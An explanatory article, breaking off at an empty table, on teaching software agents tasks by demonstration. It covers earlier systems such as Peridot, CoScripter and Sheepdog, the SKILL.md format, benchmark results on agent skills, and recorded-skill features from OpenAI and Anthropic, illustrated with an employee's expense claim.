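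Peridot, a tool for designing menus and scroll bars, has about fifty hand-written rules. If a user draws one rectangle roughly in the middle of another, a centring rule applies and Peridot asks whether she wants the inner rectangle centred. People tended to answer yes to every question, apparently because they assumed the computer was right. The same could easily happen when a current tool shows a user a finished skill file and asks her to approve it.

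Gamut guesses the most. It compares several demonstrations, adds conditions where they differ, and asks the user to highlight the relevant objects when it gets stuck. It can learn more complicated behaviour than Peridot, but its mistakes can also be more complicated. Myers and McDaniel observe that software that makes inferences can do the wrong thing even when the user has made no mistakes. They also describe a "slippery slope" in which people who see a little intelligence in a system may expect it to infer as much as a person would.

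A system can't obtain facts that exist only in the user's head by doing more inference. McDaniel's *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work* gives the example of a chess bishop, whose appearance doesn't suggest that it can only move diagonally. The user often doesn't realise she is relying on such a fact, or assumes it is obvious. Gamut therefore lets her add hints, such as an arrow showing which way a spaceship is heading.

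McDaniel also wrote that if the user doesn't know how a behaviour works, the system won't have that information either. That was true of Gamut, but a language model has learned from text how bishops move in chess and roughly how expense claims work. In his foreword to *Watch What I Do*, the computer scientist Alan Kay expected that large models of human common sense would eventually help software to recognise what users were trying to do. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they could do this without being told the goal.

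For the expense claim, a language model could probably reject most of the 729 procedures after one recording, because the date and amount usually come from the receipt, and the receipt is usually different each time. If this general knowledge settled the roles of those three values but not the roles of the portal, cost centre and approver, 3³ = 27 procedures would remain. General knowledge helps much less with these, because they depend on the company's practices and the employee's project. The model can still pick the most likely option, as agents do when written instructions are incomplete.

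Speech can further reduce the number of possible explanations. Lau and colleagues, who built SMARTedit, noticed that people naturally narrate what they are doing, and suggested using the narration to adjust the probability of each explanation. If the user said "searching", for example, the software could favour explanations that involved a search. They also imagined software that fully understood the narration, which current models come much closer to doing. PUMICE, the phone agent, got similar information by asking questions, such as what "hot" meant.

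### Why earlier systems did not catch on

The closest predecessor of today's skill files is probably CoScripter, which IBM researchers built as an add-on for the Firefox browser. It recorded what a user did on websites and wrote the steps down in something close to ordinary English. The user's colleagues could find the script on a shared site, edit it and run it.

Udell's *the social scripting continuum* (2007) reproduces a script for updating a Facebook status. The script tells the browser to go to the site, continues with steps such as "enter your password into the password textbox", and ends by entering "your status".

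The word "your" marks values that differ from person to person, so a reader can tell them apart from the fixed steps, such as clicking "Login". The fourth step of this script originally named "Password" instead of "Login", a bug that Udell found and that anyone who could read English had a chance of spotting.

CoScripter also addressed a real need. Of the 18 employees Leshed and colleagues interviewed, 13 said they learned procedures by trial and error, and one complained of entering the same values every month to pay a networking bill. After more than ten months, over 50 employees were using CoScripter regularly, which is respectable for a research prototype but modest for a large corporation. IBM eventually discontinued CoScripter.

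Tessa Lau worked on SMARTedit, CoScripter and Sheepdog, which learned to repair Windows network settings from recordings of experts. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) concludes that accurate learning wasn't enough and that poor usability was a critical barrier. She bases this on user studies and informal feedback, not a controlled comparison. The last column of the table below is an inference from how language models work.

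| Obstacle | What happened | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Handling failure | One mistake in a demonstration could leave SMARTedit unable to predict anything | It can often recognise a slip, but may fail without noticing |
| Making corrections | Sheepdog's users had to record another demonstration and retrain it | The user can edit the text or ask for a change |
| Understanding the procedure | SMARTedit described making text bold as "set the CharWeight to 1" | It can describe the steps in ordinary language |
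| Working alongside the user | Early versions of Sheepdog failed if an instant message popped up | It can usually tell that the message is irrelevant |
| Being worth the effort | People found it quicker to do short tasks by hand | It needs fewer demonstrations, but somebody still has to check its work |

Background knowledge helps most with understanding and interruptions. SMARTedit's users wanted a summary such as "delete all hyperlinks" instead of a series of small editing commands, which Lau considered a challenge for learning algorithms. Writing such a summary is now a routine task for a language model. Corrections are easier mainly because the procedure is stored as text, which CoScripter had already shown to be possible.

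Failure is a harder problem, and language models may have made it worse by making it harder to spot. When SMARTedit couldn't make sense of a demonstration, it stopped making predictions, which was annoying but obvious. A language model given the same muddled recording will probably still write fluent directions. CoScripter had a similar weakness. It could misread a step halfway through a script, go off course and still report that it had finished. Lau found that few users watched closely enough to notice.

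Better average accuracy doesn't fully solve this either. The system administrators who tried Sheepdog worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy won't keep users' trust if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

A demonstration also has to save more time than it takes. Lau counts the time spent starting the system, teaching it and supervising it. Suppose, for illustration, that the employee's claim takes six minutes by hand. If she spends 20 minutes recording it and checking the result, then two minutes supervising each later claim, she recovers the 20 minutes after five of them. If she has to watch the agent for the full six minutes every time, she never recovers the 20 minutes.

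## What a skill file is and what it does

The browser carried out a CoScripter script one command at a time. A skill file today is also readable text, but a model reads it and then decides what to do.

Anthropic introduced the skill file format on 16 October 2025. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. On 18 December, Anthropic published the format as an open standard so that a skill written for one company's agent could work in another's.

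Other companies adopted it. OpenAI's recorder saves its results as skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands, and agents opened and used them in all four. Qt, which makes tools for software developers, publishes skills for its own products. *Building an internal agent*, an account by an engineer at the company Imprint, describes adding support for skills to an agent the company had built for itself. The engineer had at first wondered whether prompts and tools would work just as well.

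Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January. They removed duplicates within each source but not across them, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower.

### The format

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least one file, called SKILL.md. A folder for the expense claim might look like this:

```
expense-claim/
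├── SKILL.md
├── references/
│   └── client-projects.md
└── scripts/
    └── check_claim.py
```

SKILL.md starts with a short header between two lines of hyphens. The header must have two fields:

- `name` has at most 64 characters, all of them lowercase letters, digits or hyphens, and must match the name of the folder.
- `description` has at most 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it.

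Optional fields can give a licence, the software the skill needs and other labels. Another optional field, which is experimental, can list tools approved in advance. Everything below the header is the body, which can take any form. The specification suggests including steps, examples and common edge cases, and recommends keeping the body under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens.

Longer material goes into separate files. By convention, `references/` holds documents for the agent to read, `scripts/` holds programs for it to run, and `assets/` holds templates, images and data. Of the 767,430 skills that Li and colleagues managed to download, 59.9% had none of these folders and consisted of a single file. A typical SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

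### A skill for the expense claim

The employee could write this SKILL.md in ten minutes or so:

```
---
name: expense-claim
description: File an expense claim in the company portal. Use
  when the user wants to claim back travel or other work costs,
  even if they don't say "expenses". Not for approving other
  people's claims or for budget reports.
---

# File an expense claim

1. Find the receipt in my email. If more than one could be
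   right, ask me.
2. Open the finance department's portal. Never use the old
   portal, even though it still accepts logins.
3. Enter the purchase date and the total from the receipt, and
   attach the receipt as a PDF.
4. Choose cost centre 4120. For client visits, look up the cost
   centre in references/client-projects.md.
5. Make my project lead the approver, not my line manager,
   because the project's budget pays. If she is on leave,
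   choose her deputy.
6. If a fare is over $200, attach the travel approval too.
7. Run scripts/check_claim.py on the values in the form and fix
   any problem it reports.
8. Show me the form and wait for my approval before submitting.
```

| Part of the file | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Use when…" and "Not for…" | Help the model decide whether to open the file |
| Step 1 | Covers a case in which the agent should ask and not guess |
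| Step 2 | States a prohibition that no recording could show |
| Step 3 | Makes the date, amount and receipt parameters, and gives their source |
| Step 4 | Fixes one value, with an exception whose details are in another file |
| Step 5 | Gives a reason, which helps if she changes projects |
| Step 6 | Adds a condition that her $86.40 October fare didn't meet |
| Step 7 | Leaves a mechanical check to a program |
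| Step 8 | Keeps the final decision with her |

The file could still be wrong, of course, and she would have to remember to update it when the cost centre changes.

### How the agent loads it

An agent doesn't read all its skills before starting work. It loads them in stages, which the specification calls progressive disclosure. For the October claim, the stages would be these:

1. When the session starts, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. Each takes about 100 tokens.
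2. The employee types "File my October expense claim." The model now has her request and the list of descriptions in its context window, but not the eight steps.
3. If the model judges that `expense-claim` is relevant, it uses a tool to read SKILL.md, and the whole body enters the context window.
4. Step 4 mentions `client-projects.md`. Her train ticket wasn't for a client visit, so the agent has no need to open that file.
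5. At step 7 the agent runs the script. It can do this without reading the code, so only the script's output has to enter the context window.

With 50 skills installed, the first stage would take about 5,000 tokens. Loading all 50 bodies, at typical length, would take about 60,000, most of them irrelevant to the task. Loading less text costs less and also improves accuracy, because models recall details less reliably as the context window fills up.

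The drawback is that the agent must decide whether to open a skill file based on a description of only a few lines. The results in *Work2Skill* don't cover this decision, because its agents already had the text of the right skill.

### When the description is wrong

Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* puts it bluntly: the description "carries the entire burden of triggering". The eight steps could be perfect and still make no difference. These are some ways to get the description wrong:

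| Description | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| "Helps with expenses." | "Can I get my train fare back?" may not trigger it, while "Approve Sam's expense claim" may |
| "Fills in the form on the finance portal." | It covers how the skill works, but she will ask for her money and not mention a form |
| "Use for anything involving travel, money or receipts." | It may load when she wants help planning a holiday |

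It is harder to notice when the agent hasn't used a skill. The agent can file a claim without it, and will probably send that claim to her line manager. She may then conclude that the skill is faulty and start rewriting step 5, even though the agent never read it.

Even if a skill has a good description, an agent may not use it for a task that looks easy. According to the same guide, agents usually consult skills only when a task seems to need knowledge they lack, so "read this PDF" may not trigger a PDF skill. An expense form also looks easy, but the agent needs the file because it can't tell from the form that this employee's approver is unusual.

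The guide recommends testing a description with about 20 realistic requests, half of which should trigger the skill. Among those that should not, the most useful are near misses, such as a request to approve somebody else's claim. Qt's descriptions explicitly rule out some near misses. For example, its skill for QML, a language for designing interfaces, should load when a user wants code written or fixed, but not when she asks how something works.

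A model may open a skill on one attempt and not on the next, so the guide suggests running each request three times, which makes 60 runs to test one description. Anthropic offers a skill called `skill-creator` that automates the process, but few people will go to this trouble for a skill that handles a monthly expense claim.

### Skills and their neighbours

Several other ways of customising an agent overlap with skills.

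| | What it provides | When it applies | For the expense claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A request and its details | In one conversation | "File my October claim" |
| Project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | Standing instructions for one project | Whenever the agent works on that project | "Charge this project's travel to 4120" |
| Memory | Facts saved from earlier work | When software puts them back in the context window | She bought a train ticket on 14 October |
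| Tool connection | Access to another program | When the model calls it | Permission to search her email |
| Macro | A fixed series of actions | When somebody runs it | October's clicks, repeated exactly |
| Fine-tuning | Changes to the model's weights | In every conversation with that model | Training on thousands of old claims |
| Skill file | Directions for a kind of task | When the model opens it | The eight steps above |

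AGENTS.md is the closest thing to a skill file, since it is also a text file of instructions. Coding agents read it when they start work on a project, so it suits rules that apply to nearly all the work in that project.

Skills complement tool connections. A connection to the employee's email lets an agent search her messages, but the agent still needs to know which receipt to look for and what to do with it. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and Anthropic presents skills as a way to teach agents the workflows that use that software.

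The boundaries between skills, memories and project files aren't sharp. Li and colleagues define a skill as procedural guidance for a class of tasks, but admit that plenty of useful text mixes procedures with facts. Cost centre 4120, for example, is a fact that could reasonably go in any of the three, as long as it's in the context window when the agent fills in the form.

### Guidance, not program code

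The instruction "Never use the old portal" in a skill file makes an agent less likely to open the portal, but doesn't prevent it as a rule in a program's code would. The model may still open the portal because it also responds to everything else in its context window.

The script in step 7 is program code and gives the same result every time for the same input. But it runs only if the model decides to run it, and Anthropic describes scripts as something Claude executes "at its discretion". The script also checks only the values the agent passes to it. If the agent has selected 4210 in the dropdown but passes 4120, the number it meant to select, the claim will pass the check.

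A company that needs a firm rule has to enforce it where the model can't overlook it. It could switch off the old portal, or have the new one reject any unapproved fare over $200.

The looseness also has advantages. If the finance department renames "Cost centre" to "Budget code" and moves it to another page, a macro will probably fail or type the number into the wrong box, whereas an agent following the skill will probably work out what happened. The agent can adapt because it interprets the instructions, but that interpretation can also lead it to skip a step.

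### How much do written skills help?

The main evidence comes from *SkillsBench*, for which Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science, software and office work. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. Contributors supplied skills for each task, which they took from public collections or based on their own expertise. The researchers ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, using 18 combinations of model and harness, and a program checked the results.

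On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The pass rate rose by 12.6 points in office work and 28.8 in natural science.

This replaces an earlier figure of 16.2 points, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports from the benchmark's first version. Pass rates in that version rose from 24.3% to 40.6%. The two gains are close but come from different versions of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current task set with an earlier one and found 79 tasks in common, some of which had changed.

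One of the office tasks was to build pivot tables in Excel. Without skills, agents loaded the data but usually couldn't create a proper pivot table, and passed 1.9% of the time. With directions for the right software library, they passed 40.7%. The most successful skills generally supplied details that, like cost centre 4120, an agent couldn't infer, such as where to find the official data or what format a file had to have.

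An ordinary user should probably expect a smaller improvement than the average. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which partly selected for success. They also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. And they didn't test whether the same amount of other text would have helped.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues examined what the agents had done and found that some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, or replaced an approach that the model would have handled better by itself. They recommend that a skill specify when its method doesn't apply and include a simpler alternative.

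Do long skills do harm? The current results don't show that:

| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the tasks | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
| Next quarter, up to the median length | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Above the median, except the very longest | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% or so | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

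Tasks with the longest skill texts gained almost nothing, but there were only five of them. The comparison is also between different tasks rather than between long and short versions of the same skill, and a task that needs a very long text may be harder to teach. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer, but the same caution applies. Keeping a skill short is still sensible because a short skill is easier for a person to check.

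### Choosing a skill and following it

In *SkillsBench*, the agent usually had only a handful of skills to choose from, and all of them were relevant. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the choice harder in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They took 84 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark and collected 34,198 other skills from public sources. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

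| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, loaded only if it chose to | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Five skills that it found by searching the whole collection, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same search, with the right skills removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

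When the agent had the right skills available and no others, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Adding distracting skills lowered this to 31%, even though the total was typically just five. The distracting skills came from a search for material related to the task, so they looked relevant, as a skill for the previous expense portal would.

The last three rows are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to download a skill instead of writing one. Skills that strangers had written for roughly similar tasks added 3 points for Claude, and the two other models did slightly worse with them than with no skills. Liu and colleagues also argue that the original benchmark was too generous. In a task about finding flood days at river stations, for example, the three supplied skills came close to spelling out the solution. *SkillsBench* had screened for leaked answers, but when a skill is written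 for a narrow task, expertise can't be cleanly separated from the answer. An employee's own expense skill is also very narrow, so in this respect the generous conditions are closer to hers.

Agents can also become worse at choosing the right skill as the library grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), another survey, reports a controlled test in which agents chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills. Accuracy fell to 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256. The library size at which accuracy starts to drop depends on how distinct the skills are and how clearly their descriptions distinguish them. One employee is unlikely to have 256 skills, but a company that lets everybody share recordings could soon accumulate that many.

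Opening a skill doesn't guarantee success. In *SkillsBench*, GPT-5.5 running in Codex opened a relevant skill in 99.2% of runs and passed 66.5% of them. Liu and colleagues found that another model, Kimi K2.5, did no better when forced to load every skill than when it chose which ones to load.

These pass rates don't distinguish an agent that ignored a skill from one that followed it and failed. *SkillCoach* (2026) proposes scoring whether an agent selected a skill, meaning that it read the SKILL.md file, separately from whether it then followed the directions. Likewise, if a claim goes to the wrong approver, the employee should check whether the agent opened the file before she edits it.

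### Skills for clicking and typing

*SkillsBench* tasks run in a terminal, where an agent types commands. An expense portal may instead require computer use. In *CUA-Skill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 450 small skills for common Windows programs, such as Excel, Word and Chrome.

Each of these skills specifies an application, a purpose, a set of parameters and a graph of possible actions, with branches for events such as an unexpected dialogue box. Some parameters, such as a cost centre chosen from a dropdown, have a fixed list of valid values, while others, such as an amount, are open. The model selects a skill and fills in its parameters, and software then carries out the actions. These skills are not SKILL.md files, and they leave the model much less room for interpretation than a page of directions does.

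On WindowsAgentArena, a standard set of desktop tasks, the library raised GPT-5's success rate from 34.6% to 50.3%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 19.6% to 28.1%, and a smaller open model's from 6.5% to 11.8%. GPT-5 gained the most in percentage points, though the smaller open model had the largest relative gain.

Chen and colleagues' Excel skills succeeded on every test task assembled from the library. But when the agent had to decide which skills to use on realistic Excel tasks, it completed 6 out of 24.

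### Skills that agents write for themselves

Because writing skills takes time, Li and colleagues tested whether agents could do it, using three combinations of model and harness. In one session, an agent studied a task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills at all. In the benchmark's first version, the drop was 1.3 points.

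The cause of this poor result isn't clear. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the new skills, so their contents can't have made its work worse. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task.

Bad content did cause some failures. For a task about a 3D scan, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The next agent ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The benchmark later began accepting answers based on millimetres, so even this example is less clear than it seems.)

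An agent that tries a procedure before writing it down may do better. Liu, Ji and colleagues had agents search for skills, attempt the task, judge their own work and rewrite the skills accordingly. When the right skills were available to find, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. It didn't help when those skills were missing, and it made Kimi's results worse, apparently because Kimi misjudged which skills were useful.

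*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends trial and error with an agent that explores an application systematically, opening menus and trying functions one after another. The agent saves procedures that work as skills. It also records the failure when repeated attempts don't work, so that it can later give up quickly on a task it is unlikely to manage.

The researchers tested this on 113 tasks in programs such as the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice suite. Existing agents succeeded at most 10% of the time in each category, while theirs succeeded 25% to 37% of the time. Their agent also took about half a minute per task, while some of the others took over ten minutes. These gains can't be attributed to the saved skills alone, because the system also included a small model fine-tuned to plan tasks and hand-designed techniques for precise mouse work.

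An agent can learn by exploring where the cost centre menu is, but not that this employee's claims belong to cost centre 4120. She has to provide that information, either in writing or in a recording.

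## How a recording becomes a skill

Instead of writing those eight steps, the employee could record her October claim and have a model write them. The user guides for OpenAI's and Anthropic's recorders explain what she would do before and after recording, but not how the model turns her clicks into a skill file. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research system from Baidu, the Chinese search company, does each stage of the conversion, and the researchers have released their code.

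### OpenAI's Record & Replay

OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 for the Mac version of its Codex app. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* gives the example of uploading a YouTube video with its thumbnail and subtitles. The feature works only if computer use is switched on, and it wasn't initially available in most of Europe.

The employee opens the app's plugin menu and selects "Record a skill". Codex shows her a suggested prompt, and she can add context to it. OpenAI recommends telling Codex the goal and which inputs might vary before the recording begins. She could write, "I'm going to file an expense claim. The receipt, date and amount are different every month." This rules out treating those three values as fixed, which cuts the number of procedures that fit one recording from 729 to 2³ × 3³ = 216.

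Codex then asks for permission to record, and she approves when she is ready. While she files the claim, it captures her actions and whatever window content is "needed to learn the workflow". It is unclear from this wording how much of the screen is captured. Recording continues until she stops it from the menu bar or an on-screen overlay, or tells Codex she has finished. Vaughan gives a limit of 30 minutes, which isn't in OpenAI's guide.

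Codex inspects the recording and drafts a skill that covers when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. The user can edit the draft or ask Codex to refine it. OpenAI suggests using this stage to add preferences that the recording doesn't show, such as naming conventions, default values for fields and decision points.

In November, she opens a new thread, asks Codex to use the skill and supplies whatever has changed. Codex can do the work through computer use, browser actions, connected plugins or a mix of these, so it might fetch the receipt through an email plugin even though she downloaded it by hand in October.

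### Anthropic's Record a skill

Anthropic launched Record a skill on 21 July 2026 in the desktop version of Cowork. Android Authority reported that it was rolling out to the Pro, Max and Team subscription plans. The feature requires a Mac. The first time the employee uses it, the operating system asks her permission to track the mouse and keyboard and record the screen. As she works, a bar shows how many steps have been captured. At the end she clicks "Done", or "Discard" to delete the recording.

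The microphone is on unless the employee mutes it, and Anthropic suggests using it to explain why she skips a step or chooses one option over another. For example, when she replaces her line manager's name with her project lead's, she could say, "My project's budget pays for this, so my project lead approves it."

Narration helps only if it adds something to the recording, though. A commenter on OpenAI's announcement of its own recorder complained that the audio is often just "I click here and then there", which is hard for both people and AI to follow.

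A recording can last about ten minutes, and a countdown appears when roughly a minute is left. At zero, recording stops and Claude receives everything captured so far, just as if the user had clicked "Done". A six-minute expense claim fits within the limit, but if the employee spent nine minutes looking for the receipt, Claude might draft a skill from a recording that ended before she had chosen an approver.

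Claude reviews the recording and shows her a proposal card. If the skill is new, she can save or dismiss it. If the recording overlaps with a skill she already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill, and she can update it or dismiss the proposal. She should check that the update hasn't dropped a line she wrote herself, such as the ban on the old portal. She has to expand the card to read the skill, so she could easily save it unread.

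Journalists from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 tried the feature soon after its launch. They report in 华尔街见闻's *Claude重磅上新* that they saved a recorded skill, called it with a slash command in chat and found that it worked without further adjustment.

| | OpenAI's Record & Replay | Anthropic's Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 18 June 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Platform at launch | Codex app for Mac | Claude app for Mac |
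| Input | Actions, window content and context typed beforehand | Screen video, clicks, typing and optional speech |
| Time limit | None in OpenAI's guide | About 10 minutes |
| Review | Edit the draft or ask Codex to refine it | Read the proposal, then save, update or dismiss it |
| Later use | New thread, with the values that have changed | Like any other skill in Claude |

On 16 September, Anthropic began making Cowork's features available in every conversation on Pro and Max plans, and users' existing skills carried over. Large organisations got the same change in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026).

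On 20 November, Anthropic brought computer use to Team and Enterprise plans in beta, which was a more important change for recorded skills. Team users could record work in desktop programs from July, but until November Claude could not operate those programs for them in the same way. This limitation mattered less for an expense portal, because Claude's browser extension was already available on Team plans and could fill in a web form.

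Anthropic's release notes list no changes to the recorder itself through November. They don't list its launch either, so it may have reached Windows or other plans without an entry.

### Working out what each click acted on

OmegaUse-SOP turns demonstrations into directions for standard operating procedures (SOPs), an organisation's set ways of carrying out tasks. Its four modules are Observe, Reason, Configure and Execute.

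**Observe** captures the demonstration. Each time the user clicks or types, it saves a screenshot from just before the action, to show what she was looking at when she decided what to do. It also stores the type of action, the time, its place in the sequence and, for a click, the position on the screen. Two image-recognition programs find the buttons, icons and text in the screenshot, and Observe cuts out the item she clicked. It combines consecutive keystrokes into one entry, so "86.40" takes one line of the action log instead of five.

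A log of the employee's October claim might contain the events in the first column below. The other two columns show what a model would have to infer from them.

| Recorded event | What it acted on | Step in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Left click at (1104, 180) | "New claim" button | Start a new claim |
| Typed "14 October" | Date box | Enter the purchase date from the receipt |
| Typed "86.40" | Amount box | Enter the total from the receipt |
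| Left clicks at (655, 388) and (655, 462) | Cost centre list, then "4120" | Choose cost centre 4120 |
| Left click at (1390, 52) | Close button on a chat message | None |
| Typed "Maria Lind" | Approver box, which had contained her line manager's name | Change the approver to Maria Lind |
| Left click at (1104, 815) | "Submit" button | Submit the claim |

**Reason** fills in the second column. For each click, a model that can interpret images receives the screenshot from before the click, a picture of the item clicked and, if available, a screenshot from after it. The recording already shows that the user clicked and where, so the model only has to identify the item and describe how to find it again. For the cost centre, it might write, "Select 4120 in the list below the Amount box."

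Keystrokes have no screen coordinates, so the model uses the screenshot to explain where and why the user typed. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the model turns a bare record of typed text into "type the project name into the project-name field".

Observe records typing, keyboard shortcuts and three kinds of click, but not scrolling or dragging. If the employee scrolled through forty cost centres to reach 4120, the log would skip from opening the list to selecting the number. An agent could probably work out the missing step, since Execute allows it to scroll. The missing step would be harder to work out if she had attached her receipt by dragging the file into the form.

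### From a list of steps to a skill file

The third column of the table requires more judgement. The two clicks on the cost centre list belong together as one step, while the click that closed a chat message doesn't belong in the procedure. Reason doesn't make such changes because it is meant to describe each recorded action, not to plan a better workflow, so its output stays close to the demonstration, including irrelevant clicks. *Work2Skill* goes further and has a model search the recording for general rules, steps that depend on earlier ones, and ways to check that the task is complete.

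Somebody must also separate parameters from fixed values. In OmegaUse-SOP's Configure module, the user marks the values that should change from one task to the next and can add rules that the recording didn't show, such as clearing a box before typing in it. In OpenAI's product, she can say beforehand which inputs vary, and Codex includes them in its draft for her to check. This takes less effort, but she may not notice if Codex guesses wrong.

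From the October recording, a model might draft this:

```
---
name: file-expense-claim
description: File a travel expense claim in the finance portal.
  Use when the user asks to claim back a travel cost.
---

# File an expense claim

Input: the receipt, as a PDF.

1. Open the finance department's portal and start a new claim.
2. Enter the purchase date and total from the receipt.
3. Choose cost centre 4120.
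4. Change the suggested approver to Maria Lind.
5. Attach the receipt and submit the claim.

Check: the portal shows a claim number and "Submitted".
```

This is a decent draft that includes both the cost centre and the unusual approver. The final check is useful because, without it, an agent might stop after clicking "Submit" and not notice an error message.

Two of its lines need correcting. Step 4 uses her project lead's name instead of the role, which will be wrong when the lead is on leave or the employee changes projects. Step 5 has the agent submit the claim without showing it to her first. This matches what she did in the recording, but she may not want an agent to do the same.

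She also has to notice what the draft leaves out. It doesn't mention the old portal, the travel approval for fares over $200 or the different cost centres for client visits, because none of them came up in October. These omissions are harder to catch than a wrong name, which she can see on the page. She could type the missing details in, or mention them aloud during the recording if she thinks of them.

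### The November claim

In November, the employee has an $52.00 receipt dated 11 November, and her project lead's deputy is approving claims. With OmegaUse-SOP, the **Execute** module would go through the procedure one step at a time:

1. It takes a screenshot of the portal and retrieves the material for the current step only: the original event, the description from Reason, any rules the user added and the new values. Professional procedures can run to hundreds of steps, and giving the model all of them at once would make it less accurate.
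2. The model chooses an action, such as typing "52.00" into the Amount box.
3. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot.
4. The model compares this with the screen that followed the same step in the demonstration, and judges whether to continue. Its prompt tells it to tolerate harmless differences, such as the position of the cursor or the time on the clock.
5. If the screens differ in a way that suggests a mistake, a person can tell the system to continue, try again or stop.

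Most macros have no equivalent of the fourth step. If the portal logs the employee out halfway through, the agent will see a login page where October's recording showed a form, and it can stop before typing the amount into the wrong box. Catching an error when it happens also prevents later steps from building on it.

But the comparison works only if the demonstration shows what should happen. If the agent follows the uncorrected draft and enters Maria Lind as the approver, the screen will match October's even though she is on leave. The deputy's name would be correct but would look like a deviation. The model also can't simply look for differences, because the amount should change from October's while the cost centre stays the same, so it has to distinguish parameters from fixed values.

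### Testing it on solar-power software

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on PVsyst 7.2, a program that engineers use to design solar power systems. They based five tasks on the work of a client in the power industry that simulates the annual electricity output of planned solar plants. The tasks were to import weather data, set the orientation of the panels, configure the connection to the grid, enter detailed energy losses and run the simulation.

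Three models attempted each task with only a high-level instruction, then with a skill made from a demonstration. Experts in the field judged the results. In the results below, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three trials. For the middle column, Qwen3-VL received the raw log of the demonstration, without the descriptions that Reason adds.

| Task | Passed with an instruction only | Qwen3-VL with the raw log | Passed with the full skill |
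|---|---|---|---|
| Import weather data | None | Failed | All three models |
| Set panel orientation | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Passed | All three models |
| Configure grid connection | GPT-5.5 | Failed | All three models |
| Enter detailed losses | None | Failed | All three models |
| Run simulation | All three models | Passed | All three models |
| **Score** | **Qwen3-VL 1/5, GPT-5.5 3/5, Opus 4.7 2/5** | **2/5** | **5/5 for each** |

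The gains were largest on the tasks that needed the most specialist knowledge. To enter the losses, for example, an agent had to set figures for heat, electrical resistance and ageing across several panels of the program. Without the skill, all three models failed both this task and the weather data import in all three trials.

With the raw log, Qwen3-VL did only one task better than with no demonstration. The record of clicks and coordinates therefore wasn't much use to it until a model had worked out what the clicks meant. The researchers tried this with only one model and five tasks, and a stronger model might get more out of the log.

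The perfect scores don't show that the skills were reliable. Suppose a model with a skill succeeds in 70% of its attempts at any task. If it passes a task by succeeding at least once in three trials, it has a 97.3% chance of passing each task (1 − 0.3³) and an 87% chance of passing all five (0.973⁵). Three such models would all score 5/5 about two times in three. With the same 70% success rate, an employee who files one claim a month and gets one attempt at each would have three or four failed claims a year.

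People had also improved the skills in response to the models' mistakes. During trials, an expert saw a model click the wrong arrow when changing the number of solar modules, so the expert added a rule that the down arrow lowers the value and the up arrow raises it. A model also kept a value from the recorded instructions when the user had asked for a different one, so the expert added a rule to give priority to the user's values, such as a panel tilt of 35°.

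Xiao and colleagues treat this kind of revision as part of the method, which they call "SOP engineering" by analogy with prompt engineering. Revising a skill this way is sensible for real work, but both corrections concerned tasks in the test, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a skill made from one recording would perform without revision.

The experiment also compared a full set of directions with almost none. A written manual for the same five tasks might have done just as well. The experiment is good evidence that detailed directions help, but it can't show whether recording them was better than writing them down.

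### Why this isn't a macro

A macro made from the October log would click at (655, 462) even if a new cost centre had moved "4120" down a line. An agent with the skill file would look for "4120" on the current screen, which is why Vaughan insists that Record & Replay is not a macro recorder.

Agents differ in how far they can depart from the demonstration. OmegaUse-SOP keeps the original events and screenshots and follows the demonstrated order, so it has a definite record to check against. Codex works from the skill's text and can use a different tool from the one demonstrated. If the company redesigned its portal, the old screenshots would no longer be reliable, but the written instruction "Choose cost centre 4120" would still make sense.

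Several things can go wrong between the recording and a later run, and some of them would be hard to spot:

| Stage | Possible failure | What the employee might see |
|---|---|---|
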